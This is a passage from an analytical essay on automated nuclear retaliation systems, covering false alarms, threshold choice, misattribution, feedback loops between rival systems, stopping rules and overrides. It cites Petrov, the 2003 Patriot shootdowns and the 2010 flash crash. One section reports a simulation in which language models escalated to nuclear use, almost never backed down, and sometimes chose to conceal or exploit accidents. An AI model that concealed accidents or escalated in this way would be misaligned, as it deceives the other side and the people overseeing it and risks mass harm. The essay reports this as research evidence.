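Much of this dispute is about abilities that only software agents could have. Governments cannot rewrite their own motives or simulate each other in enough detail to detect a commitment. They learn about each other's weapons from spies, satellites and speeches, so the model with a delay of *L* days describes them better than the arguments about what an agent can infer by reasoning alone.

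Governments answer to voters and allies and have a sense of honour, so they may refuse a threat that an actor concerned only with consequences would give in to. Their willingness to refuse gives a rival less reason to start a race, but it makes conflict more likely if the rival starts one anyway.

Other assumptions fit states fairly well. Kokotajlo noted that brutal threats and costly fights still happen among humans, especially under anarchy. No higher authority can force nuclear powers to settle. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only workable alternative to costly conflict in their 2007 model was for one negotiator to have strong authority over the other. One department of a company may have that authority over another, but a nuclear power is unlikely to grant it to a rival.

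Automation also makes states more like the agents in Kokotajlo's post. He argued that AI systems could make devastating commitments more easily than people could, because an AI system's code can simply be altered. A government needs years to build the sensors, bunkers and missiles for an automated retaliation system, and its rivals have a fair chance of noticing. Once the hardware exists, programmers might need only an afternoon to remove the override or widen the red line, and the change would not be visible by satellite.

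## False alarms in a system that cannot be called off

Without an override, the decision rule alone determines whether the system launches. Raising the rule's threshold makes the system less likely to respond to an attack that never happened but more likely to miss a real one. A rule that launches after a single detonation will miss very little, but one accident or faulty sensor is enough to set it off. Requiring ten detonations makes the system much safer against accidents, but it will then miss smaller attacks.

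An override involves a similar trade-off. Suppose that leaders would stop 90% of launches, whatever had triggered them. This removes 90% of false launches, but it also lowers the chance of retaliation after a real attack to 10%. In the two-move game, 10% still deters an attacker who would gain 5 from an unanswered attack. Deterring one who would gain 50 takes more than a one-third chance, so leaders would have to let more than a third of all launches proceed, including false ones. They can avoid this trade-off only if they can tell false launches from those triggered by real attacks. If they stopped 99% of the false launches and half of the others, the chance of retaliation would still be 50%, which is enough to deter either attacker.

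### How rare false triggers would have to be

Suppose that without a machine, the defender faces a 2% chance of attack each year and would lose 10 in an attack, for an average loss of 0.2 a year. A machine with no override deters every attack, but every false trigger starts a war in which the defender loses 110. These numbers are illustrative, as are others in this section unless a source is named. If false triggers occur with probability *f* a year, the average annual loss with the machine is 110*f*. The machine is therefore worth having only if *f* is below about 0.18%, or one false trigger in 550 years.

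Deterrence probably won't be perfect, and when it fails, the machine retaliates and the defender loses 110 instead of 10. Even a machine that never launched by mistake would have to deter about 91% of attacks to be worth having. If it deterred 95%, it would be worth having only if the chance of a false trigger were below about 0.08% a year.

Suppose two rivals each have such a machine, with a 0.1% chance of a false trigger each year. Each machine detects the other's launch and responds, so a false trigger on either side means war. The chance that neither machine triggers falsely in 30 years is 0.999 to the power of 60, or 94.2%, which leaves a 5.8% chance of war by error. With only one machine, the chance would be 3.0%.

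Each machine meets the 0.18% standard, but the standard gets stricter once the rival has a machine too. If the rival launches by mistake, a defender without a machine loses 10 and a defender with one loses 110. When the rival's machine has a 0.1% chance of a false trigger, the defender's machine is worth having only if its own chance is below about 0.09%, so neither 0.1% machine is worth having.

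The 5.8% figure assumes that false triggers are independent, both between the two machines and from year to year. If a single cause always set off both machines together, the figure would fall to 3.0%, because each pair of false triggers would start one war instead of two. But shared causes can also make false triggers more frequent. If one year in ten is a crisis, in which alerts and military movements raise each machine's chance of a false trigger to 1%, the chance of war by error over 30 years is about 10.8%.

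Shared causes of error raise the risk of a false alarm more inside a single machine. Suppose the machine launches only if three sensors agree, and each has a 5% chance of a false reading during some confusing event. If the errors are independent, all three sensors are wrong in 0.0125% of such events. If one in ten of each sensor's false readings comes from a fault that affects all three, such as a software error, that rises to about 0.5%, roughly 40 times as often.

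### Choosing a threshold in advance

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studied this trade-off for four allied states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to retaliate. Each state has one probability of voting for retaliation after a real attack and another of doing so when there was none. The same mathematics describes four sensors. In one of Aambø's cases, the two probabilities are 75% and 10% for every member, and his formula gives these results:

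| Votes needed to retaliate | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from radar research, plots these pairs with false retaliation on the horizontal axis and true retaliation on the vertical. A perfect rule would be in the top left corner, and a random rule would be on the diagonal.

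Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 sets of probabilities. Equal votes did best overall, and leaving the decision to one state did worst. For each weighting, he looked for the threshold with the widest gap between the rates of true and false retaliation. With equal votes, this threshold was two votes out of four, which he calls majority rule even though it is exactly half. When one set in which the votes were close to random is excluded, this rule led to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and in 12% of cases without an attack.

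Aiming for the widest gap suits nuclear weapons poorly, because it treats a missed retaliation and a mistaken one as equally bad. Suppose one ambiguous event happens every year. To keep the yearly chance of a false launch below 0.18%, the four members in the table would have to require unanimity. They would then retaliate after only 31.6% of real attacks, but that is far more than is needed to deter an attacker who would gain 5, and slightly too little to deter one who would gain 50.

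A government that writes a fixed rule has to pick one row of the table before it knows what crisis it will face, whereas human leaders can ask for more evidence when something looks odd. Aambø's results also suggest that a government should not rely too heavily on the sensor it trusts most, because in some of his cases the member with the most voting power had the worst judgement. He assumes that members make independent errors, which he admits is highly unlikely because allies share intelligence. If the same bad report persuades all four members, requiring unanimity does not help.

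### When the attacker's identity is uncertain

An automated system can also retaliate against the wrong country. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in its networks, traced them to Abu Dhabi and initially blamed Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to illustrate misidentification, which it distinguishes from false alarms and from failures to detect an attack.

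In one model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees an imperfect signal of whether anyone attacked and who it was. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. A defender that can commit to a retaliation policy in advance does better, and no attacker attacks more often than it would without the commitment.

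But the best policy retaliates more only when the evidence of an attack is clear. The stronger response makes attacks rarer, so a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms, and the defender may do best to respond to ambiguous signals less often than it would have without a commitment. In the extreme case, an automated system that deterred every attack would launch only in response to false alarms.

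Better evidence can weaken deterrence when the defender has not committed to a rule for retaliating. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States retaliates against attacks from North Korean servers, and then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When the code is missing from a later attack, American officials are less sure that North Korea was responsible and retaliate less. In their numerical example, the chance of an attack rises from a quarter to a third. A fixed rule could avoid this if it still required retaliation for attacks from North Korean servers, with or without the code.

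A fixed rule works much worse when a third party is involved. Suppose a machine fires at one named rival whenever it detects explosions on home soil. A third country that wanted the two countries to fight could set off the explosions itself. Baliga and colleagues found that attackers prefer to imitate countries already under suspicion, and a rival that a state has built such a machine to strike is an obvious choice.

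Their model leaves out the credibility problem that Kahn described, because the defender in it always wants to punish an attacker whose guilt is certain. The model supports committing to a strict standard of evidence, but it doesn't show that letting a machine decide whether to retaliate is worth the risk.

### Petrov's warning in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile launch. The Soviet Union was already on alert, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), because it feared retaliation for shooting down an airliner that had strayed into its airspace three weeks earlier. The attack had killed 269 people, including an American congressman.

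The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to assess such warnings and report them to his superiors. The system soon reported four more missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar had detected nothing, and that he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

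Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported the satellite warning as genuine. Perimeter, which entered service two years later, would not have launched on that warning, because it required explosions on Soviet territory. The case is strong evidence against a machine that launches on a satellite warning alone, but much weaker evidence against one that waits for explosions.

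Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because of how he expected the Americans to fight, which no satellite could measure. Engineers could have programmed a machine to ignore fewer than 50 missiles, but only if they had thought of that rule beforehand.

### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Other operators have had the authority to intervene but deferred to the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

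The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that when the aircraft began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have replied automatically to a radio query, did not respond. The Patriot crew fired, and both airmen died.

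The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because it was based on weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had no codes for a second IFF mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought the missing equipment might have made it harder to get the codes, so this one shortage may have weakened two safeguards.

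The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 (SpaceNews). The following week, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

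Accounts of the shootdowns disagree. The Ministry of Defence says that the battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). They may have been timing different stages of the decision. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and concluded that the crew had followed procedures. The British inquiry also criticised the procedures.

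The most important question is whether a person fired. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say the shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode, in which the system fires without crew input. The official inquiry into the Tornado shootdown is better evidence, and it says the crew launched the missile. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but in the sense that the battery lacked full contact with headquarters. The inquiry did not cover the Navy jet. A headline in the AI Incident Database says the Navy pilot died "upon approval to fire", which is too little evidence to settle whether a person fired in that case.

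Hawley blamed automation bias, which he defined as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People stop monitoring the system properly and do what it recommends. He traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this did not reach the crews' training. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war were against friendly aircraft.

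Automation bias makes an override less useful. If an officer accepts 95% of false alarms as real, the override prevents only 5% of false launches. Deferring to the system also makes retaliation after a real attack more likely, so the system behaves much as it would without an override. A nuclear officer might be more sceptical than the Patriot crew, who thought a missile was about to hit them, but would probably have even less experience of real warnings.

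Giving people more control does not necessarily solve the problem. The Army later tested new Patriot software and a command centre meant to give operators a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, and that crews had not reached the required standard in training.

### Whether automation could reduce the total number of errors

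People also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computers recorded it climbing. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants, and argue that it could also reduce the risk of nuclear accidents if used properly. Automation might also spare leaders from deciding in a hurry, as Perimeter's defenders claim.

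Patriot's automation also had benefits. By Hawley's count, American units intercepted ballistic missiles in the other nine engagements. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the "largely automatic" way the Army had operated Patriot but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design.

Better sensors could reduce both kinds of error. In the four-member example, if each member's chance of a false vote falls from 10% to 5%, a three-vote rule cuts false retaliation from 0.4% of cases to 0.05%, while the chance of retaliating after a real attack stays at 73.8%. The group can then meet the 0.18% standard without requiring unanimity. In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms also strengthens deterrence, because the defender trusts its warnings more and retaliates more readily.

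Engineers would find it hard to show that a real retaliation system was this reliable. Airlines fly millions of flights a year, so engineers can measure how often automation fails and correct it. To be 95% confident that a retaliation system's false trigger rate was below 0.18% a year, they would need to run it for about 1,650 years without a false trigger. After 30 years without one, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% a year.

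A government could learn more by running the system for years with the weapon link disconnected and recording when it would have launched. Officers would judge the same warnings without seeing the system's output. Testers would add simulated attacks and false alarms that neither the officers nor the programmers knew about in advance, and count missed attacks as well as false launches. They would also need to check whether the officers and the system made mistakes on the same warnings, because a human check would add little if they did. Some officers would instead need to see the system's recommendation before judging, so that testers could measure how often they accepted a wrong one.

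Such tests would help only if the government acted on the results. Patriot's testers had found the misclassification problem before the war, but the Army still sent crews to Iraq who had been taught to trust the system.

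## How two committed systems lock each other into conflict

Once two rivals have both activated automated retaliation systems, perhaps because each hurried to commit before the other, peace depends partly on how their rules interact. Two rules that each look sensible alone can produce lock-in, in which both systems keep fighting, as their rules require, although both governments would prefer to stop. This can happen if the rules make incompatible demands, so that each side must fight unless the other yields, if each system treats the other's response as a new attack, or if neither rule includes a condition for ending the exchange.

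### Incompatible demands

The two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* go to war because both have bound themselves to punish bullying but use different standards of a fair bargain. In the earlier example with 10 units to divide, one would insist on 6.67 and the other on 5, so their demands would total 11.67.

Two states could do the same with red lines on a map. Suppose a strait between A and B is 100 kilometres wide, and each state programs its system to attack any foreign warship within 60 kilometres of its coast. The two zones overlap in a strip 20 kilometres wide. A patrol by A's navy in that strip is inside A's own zone, so A considers it defensive, but B's system would classify the same ships as intruders. If each state values the strip at 20 and expects a war to cost it 100, either would rather give up the whole strip than fight. Splitting it down the middle would cost each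 of them only 10. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section unless a source is named.)

Both navies can satisfy their rules by staying out of the overlapping strip, which then becomes a no man's land. War becomes unavoidable only if each state has also committed itself to patrolling its whole zone. A useful test is whether any course of action satisfies both rules, which is usually possible when they only prohibit actions but may not be when they require them. In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey scenario, if NATO had automated its promise to defend Estonia, just as Russia had automated its threat, only a Russian withdrawal could have prevented a clash.

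Governments may not notice the conflict in time. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without knowing it is crossing a rival's red line. A captain who enters the strip on orders, believing B's zone extends only 40 kilometres, would escalate inadvertently. Human officers on the other side might radio a warning first, but an automated system would do so only if its programmers had thought to include that step.

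### Chained triggers

Two systems can also end up fighting without any disagreement about territory or fairness. Suppose A's system answers an attack of size *s* with one of size 1.3*s*, so that attacking is never worthwhile, and B's system does the same. A then suffers damage of size 1, perhaps because of a false trigger on B's side. A responds with 1.3, B with 1.69 and A with about 2.2. The ninth response is 10.6 times the size of the original event, although each side returned only 30% more than it received.

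The exchange passes 10 after nine responses. That takes 18 seconds if each response takes 2 seconds. If each takes 6 hours, it takes 54 hours, which gives leaders two days to telephone each other. Two-second responses would suit cyberattacks better than missiles, which need about half an hour to fly between continents. If both systems wait for explosions before responding, as Perimeter did, nine alternating missile strikes would take about four and a half hours.

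But a system that responds to launches can fire before any missile lands. By Korobushin's figures, the Soviet command system needed 73 seconds to send an order and get the missiles ready. Nine steps of 73 seconds take about 11 minutes, not counting the time needed to detect each launch, so all nine responses could be in the air before the first missile hit anything.

If B instead answers with 0.7*s*, the exchange dies out. The exchange grows if the product of the two response factors is above 1, shrinks if it is below 1, and continues at the same level if it is exactly 1.

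| A's factor | B's factor | Product | Result, starting from an event of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.69 | Passes 10 at the 9th response |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.20 | Passes 10 at the 19th response |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | Passes 10 at the 25th response |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Continues at size 1 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.91 | Shrinks by 9% each round |

In the second row, B always hits back less hard than it was hit and still ends up in a growing war. Restraint on one side prevents escalation only if it outweighs the other side's excess. The third row could describe two states that both mean to respond exactly in proportion but overestimate the damage they have suffered by 10%.

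An exchange that dies out can still be very destructive. In the last row, the responses add up to about 25 times the original event. A minimum trigger would greatly reduce that total. If both systems ignored anything smaller than 1, A would respond with 1.3, B would respond with 0.91, and the exchange would end. The same minimum would do nothing in the first three rows, where A's first response and B's reply are both above it.

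Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist working between the world wars, described arms races with a similar pair of equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' armaments. Each side builds faster the more its rival has (*k* and *l*) and slows down as its own arms become a burden (*a* and *b*). The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival. The race escalates without limit if *kl* is greater than *ab*, which is the same as (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) being above 1. *k*/*a* is the number of extra weapons the first side would eventually keep for each extra one its rival kept, so it corresponds to the response factor.

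In Richardson's equations, the restraint comes from *a* and *b*, which measure how much each society minds the burden of arms. If *k* and *l* are 0.3 and *a* and *b* are 0.4, both ratios are 0.75 and the race levels off. Halving *a* and *b* would raise the ratios to 1.5, and the race would escalate without limit. An automated system doesn't get tired of war or of paying for weapons, as people do, so any restraint has to be written into its rule.

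The loop also requires each side's sensors to register the other's response as an attack. Nuclear explosions are easy to detect, but a cautious rule might also trigger a response to signs that an attack is coming, which are ambiguous. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch if it is attacked. If A's system raises its readiness in self-defence, B's might classify this as preparation for a first strike and raise its own.

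How sensitive a government makes its system depends on whether it fears false alarms or missed attacks more. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that American officials worried mainly about false alarms, whereas Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack, partly because they doubted that their early-warning systems could detect a surprise strike. A state that worries more about missing an attack has reason to choose a sensitive trigger, which makes the system more likely to treat a rival's precautions as an attack.

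### The flash crash of 2010

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a measured case of fast automated feedback in financial markets. That afternoon, American share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started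 with. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

The program's rule failed because high volume did not mean that there were plenty of buyers. Much of the volume came from computers passing the same contracts around. A retaliation system could fail in the same way if its sensors measured something that usually accompanies an attack, such as heavy military radio traffic, and its own response produced more of it.

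The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several minutes.

A later study, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues, 2017), compared trading records from the day of the crash with those from the three days before and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse by the way they responded to the heavy selling. It took no malfunction for programs that had worked acceptably on ordinary days to amplify an unusually large shock.

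The crash differs from war in three ways. Every trader in those contracts used the same exchange, which could stop them all at once, whereas no authority can halt the weapons of two hostile states. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but the damage from an attack can't be reversed. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, who help to stop the fall, while destruction tends to give both sides more reason to fight. The crash does show that a loop between automated rules can move faster than the people in charge can respond, and that a halt of a few seconds can be enough to break it. It is not evidence of how often military systems would form such a loop.

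### The military record

Horowitz and colleagues do not describe any case of two automated military systems escalating against each other. The Patriot shootdowns and Petrov's false alarm, which they discuss, each involved one automated system and its own operators. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such escalation is unlikely, because few automated systems have had the chance to escalate against another. Perimeter, for example, never faced a counterpart. Armed forces also have reasons to keep quiet about such incidents.

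The closest case that Horowitz and colleagues discuss is VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB developed for the Soviet leadership during the Cold War. It compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to warn when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive military superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted what the leaders already believed about American intentions. The program's assessments then reinforced the leaders' fears, and the cycle repeated. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have found a numerical analysis especially convincing. In 1983 Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, fearing it was the start of a real attack.

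VRYAN formed a feedback loop with its own users. No American machine was involved, and people made every decision. If the United States had used a similar program, the higher Soviet readiness would have been one of its inputs. Frightened officials on each side would have acted on their own program's output, and their actions would have become evidence for the other side's program. Full automation would remove these officials, and with them the chance that somebody would notice that the two countries were reacting to each other.

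Horowitz and colleagues explain why this matters with the idea of tight coupling, in which one action directly causes the next with little time or opportunity for anyone to intervene. Automation tends to tighten the coupling. They add that reacting at machine speed may help one side by strengthening deterrence and giving its leaders more time, but may harm both sides if both do it. In the loop above, a government that halves its reaction time gains those advantages but also leaves everyone less time to stop the ninth response.

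### Missing stopping rules

The trading halt worked because the exchange's software already included a condition for stopping. A rule such as "if three nuclear explosions occur on our territory, launch" does not include one.

Suppose that A and B each have 100 missiles, and that each system fires one missile for every explosion it detects on its own soil. Both response factors are 1, so the war does not grow, but neither rule stops it before the missiles run out. If each missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, 200 missiles fired one at a time will take 100 hours, or just over four days. Even if the two governments agreed on a ceasefire on the first morning, the systems would still fire the remaining missiles.

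Without a stopping rule, one side's system can keep firing after the other side has stopped. Suppose A's system is programmed to strike 500 targets after a confirmed attack, and B surrenders after the fiftieth strike. The system would go on to strike the other 450 targets, even though B is no longer doing anything that could trigger a response.

Kokotajlo mentions an extreme rule of this type, which game theorists call the grim trigger. A player using it cooperates until the other side breaks the agreement once, and then punishes it forever. In theory the threat is so severe that nobody breaks the agreement. But if either side mistakes an innocent act for a violation in 1% of months, the punishment will start after only about eight years on average.

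Kokotajlo also tells a story about a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asked readers to imagine how badly things would have gone if she had been physically able to make any commitment she liked. A child who holds her breath too long will faint and start breathing again, but a retaliation system has no such safeguard unless its builders add one.

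A good stopping rule for such a system is hard to write. Sensors could detect that no explosions had occurred for a day, but a ceasefire and a pause to reload would produce the same readings. An enemy that knew how long the pause had to be could hold fire for that long to stop the retaliation, and then attack again.

A slow weapon can create a similar problem even if a human leader orders its launch. Horowitz and colleagues discuss Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered torpedo also known as Status-6. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and more than two days from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, Russian leaders would have to negotiate an end to the war while a nuclear strike was on its way to an American city. A recall system would reduce the problem, but radio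 works badly under water, and hackers might exploit the link.

### Why deterrence fails between fixed rules

Threatening a worse punishment would not keep two such systems from fighting. A threat works by changing a choice. In the two-move game, the attacker compares a gain of 5 with a loss of 100 and decides not to attack. A system with a fixed rule makes no such comparison, so if B raised the punishment from 100 to 1,000, A's system would still launch under the same conditions.

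The threat of punishment could influence governments while they are still deciding whether to commit. Once both systems are on, harsher punishment only makes the war more destructive.

Once both drivers in Chicken have thrown away their steering wheels, neither can influence the other. But threats could still influence the people around the two systems. A government that fears B's machine may keep its ships out of disputed waters, cancel a missile test or use an override if it has one. Deterrence between two fixed rules therefore depends on people avoiding the triggers. It gives no protection against unintended triggers such as accidents or false alarms, or after the exchange has begun, when human leaders would have the strongest reasons to stop.

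### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An automated system could use AI to weigh consequences instead of following a fixed rule, in which case it could still be deterred and might decide to stop. Michael Carl Haas of ETH Zurich, whom Horowitz and colleagues quote, argued that such a system would become "an additional actor participating in the crisis", although its algorithms and objectives would constrain it tightly.

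This flexibility would weaken the commitment. After an attack, a system that cared about its country's losses would hold fire for the same reason as Kahn's president. A government that wanted a firm commitment would have to train the system to retaliate regardless, which would make it close to a fixed rule again. Without that training, lock-in would depend on how two such systems judged each other.

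*AI Arms and Influence* offers some evidence on how two committed systems lock each other into conflict. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

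The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. They saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers the simulation used to rank them. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, which included announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make it more extreme. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

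Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions after which he could observe the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. The rate was 18% for actions at or above the tactical threshold, which is a limited nuclear strike on a military target. An appendix gives 14% for nuclear use (4 of 28 turns), but that sample is too small for the difference to matter. Even if the 28 turns were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 33%.

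The models could back down but almost never did. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

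Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its own accident might convince the opponent that it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A system that follows a fixed rule can explain an accident to the other side only if its programmers provided for this. The models could have explained their accidents, but sometimes reasoned that keeping quiet would help them.

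Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which two sides that believe each other's threats escalate faster. His example is Claude's game against itself, which reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But GPT-5.2 was also rated highly credible, and its game against itself lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so the results do not show that credibility caused the faster escalation.

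GPT-5.2's restraint also depended on whether the game had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. One reason may be that a player with no future turns has nothing to gain by waiting. A government that tested such a system only in crises without deadlines could greatly overestimate its safety.

Some of this escalation came from the design of the game. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A model that backed down alone therefore lost territory, so the rules rewarded responses larger than the opponent's, much like a response factor above 1. The scenarios also encouraged escalation through warnings that weakness would lead allies to defect or embolden rivals and, in one case, that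 failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

The 25% figure is also closer to a measure of compellence than of deterrence, which is easier to achieve. If a model stayed at the conventional level because it feared nuclear escalation, Payne had no nuclear action to count. To tell whether nuclear actions had any effect, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after conventional ones.

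Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that the scenarios cover only a small sample of possible crises. He also expected newer versions to replace the models soon, and all three companies have since released them. He notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The tournament is therefore evidence that a system able to weigh consequences may still fail to stop, but it can't be used to estimate how often a real system would do so.

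A better test of lock-in would replay the same crises with newer models and change one thing at a time. Some games would count deaths in the score. Others would let the two sides agree to de-escalate together, so that neither lost territory by going first. A third set would replace one or both models with a fixed rule. If two models ended their wars no sooner than two fixed rules did, giving the systems judgement would have done very little to reduce lock-in.

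## Commitments designed to prevent a collision

Lock-in comes from rules that nobody can stop and that take no account of each other, and designers could change both features. Before adopting a safer design, a state would want to know whether it is worth having if the rival changes nothing, and whether the rival could exploit it. (The numbers in this section are invented unless the text names a source.)

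### Overrides, delays and stopping rules

Suppose leaders with an override would stop seven in ten retaliatory launches, cutting the chance of retaliation after an attack from 100% to 30%. By the earlier thresholds, that is still enough to deter an attacker who would gain 5 from an unanswered attack (which requires a 4.8% chance), but not one who would gain 50 (which requires 33.3%). The defender could deter the second attacker too by raising the punishment from 100 to 117, but any false launch that leaders failed to stop would then do more damage.

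A state has good reason to adopt an override even if its opponent does not. In the earlier example, a machine was worth having only if it triggered falsely less than once in 550 years. If leaders stop 70% of false launches too, a false trigger once in 165 years is acceptable, provided that the machine still deters.

The rival can exploit the people who control the override, for example by forging an order to cancel or by threatening a second strike unless the leaders call off their response to the first. Even so, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping people involved in nuclear decisions.

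A delay between the trigger and the launch can filter out false alarms, unlike an override used equally on all launches. Suppose new evidence exposes half of the remaining false alarms in each hour of waiting, and leaders cancel those launches. Suppose also that after a real attack, damage and enemy action reduce the system's chance of being able to launch by 5% an hour.

| Delay | False launches that still go ahead | Chance of retaliating after a real attack |
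|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 95% |
| 6 hours | 1.6% | 74% |
| 12 hours | 0.02% | 54% |
| 24 hours | Almost none | 29% |

A six-hour delay prevents over 98% of false launches and still deters either attacker. But if the system's chance of retaliating halves each hour, perhaps because its missiles sit in silos the enemy can find, that chance falls to 1.6% after six hours. States with vulnerable forces can therefore delay the least, and they are also the states most attracted to automation.

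The table assumes that leaders cancel only false alarms, but Kahn's president would also use the six hours to call off retaliation for a real attack. One remedy is to let the system cancel a launch only if further readings fail to confirm the explosions, whatever the leaders want. This keeps the threat credible but gives up the kind of human judgement that Petrov used.

Delay helps even if only one side adopts it. In the chain of nine responses described earlier, two systems that each took two seconds to respond finished in 18 seconds. If A alone waits six hours before each of its five responses, the chain takes 30 hours, which gives both governments time to talk.

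A limit on automatic launches also works if only one side adopts it. In the one-for-one exchange, the two systems fired a total of 200 missiles before stopping. If A's system switches itself off after ten launches, the exchange ends after a total of 20, even if B's system has no limit. A rival could try to exhaust the ten launches and then attack, so A's leaders would need to keep the rest of the arsenal under their own control.

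The two governments could also build a stop order that works only if both of them send it. Neither government alone could then stop the other's system, and a forged order from one side would have no effect. Since both governments want to stop under lock-in, such an order seems to solve the problem.

A stop order issued jointly by both governments would ruin deterrence if the systems accepted it before any retaliation. Right after an attack, neither side wants retaliation, so both would send the order before the system launched, and an attacker who foresaw this would attack. The systems should therefore accept a joint stop order only after a first, limited response. The attacker would then still expect punishment, and the governments could prevent later responses if their communications survived the first.

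### Rules that read each other

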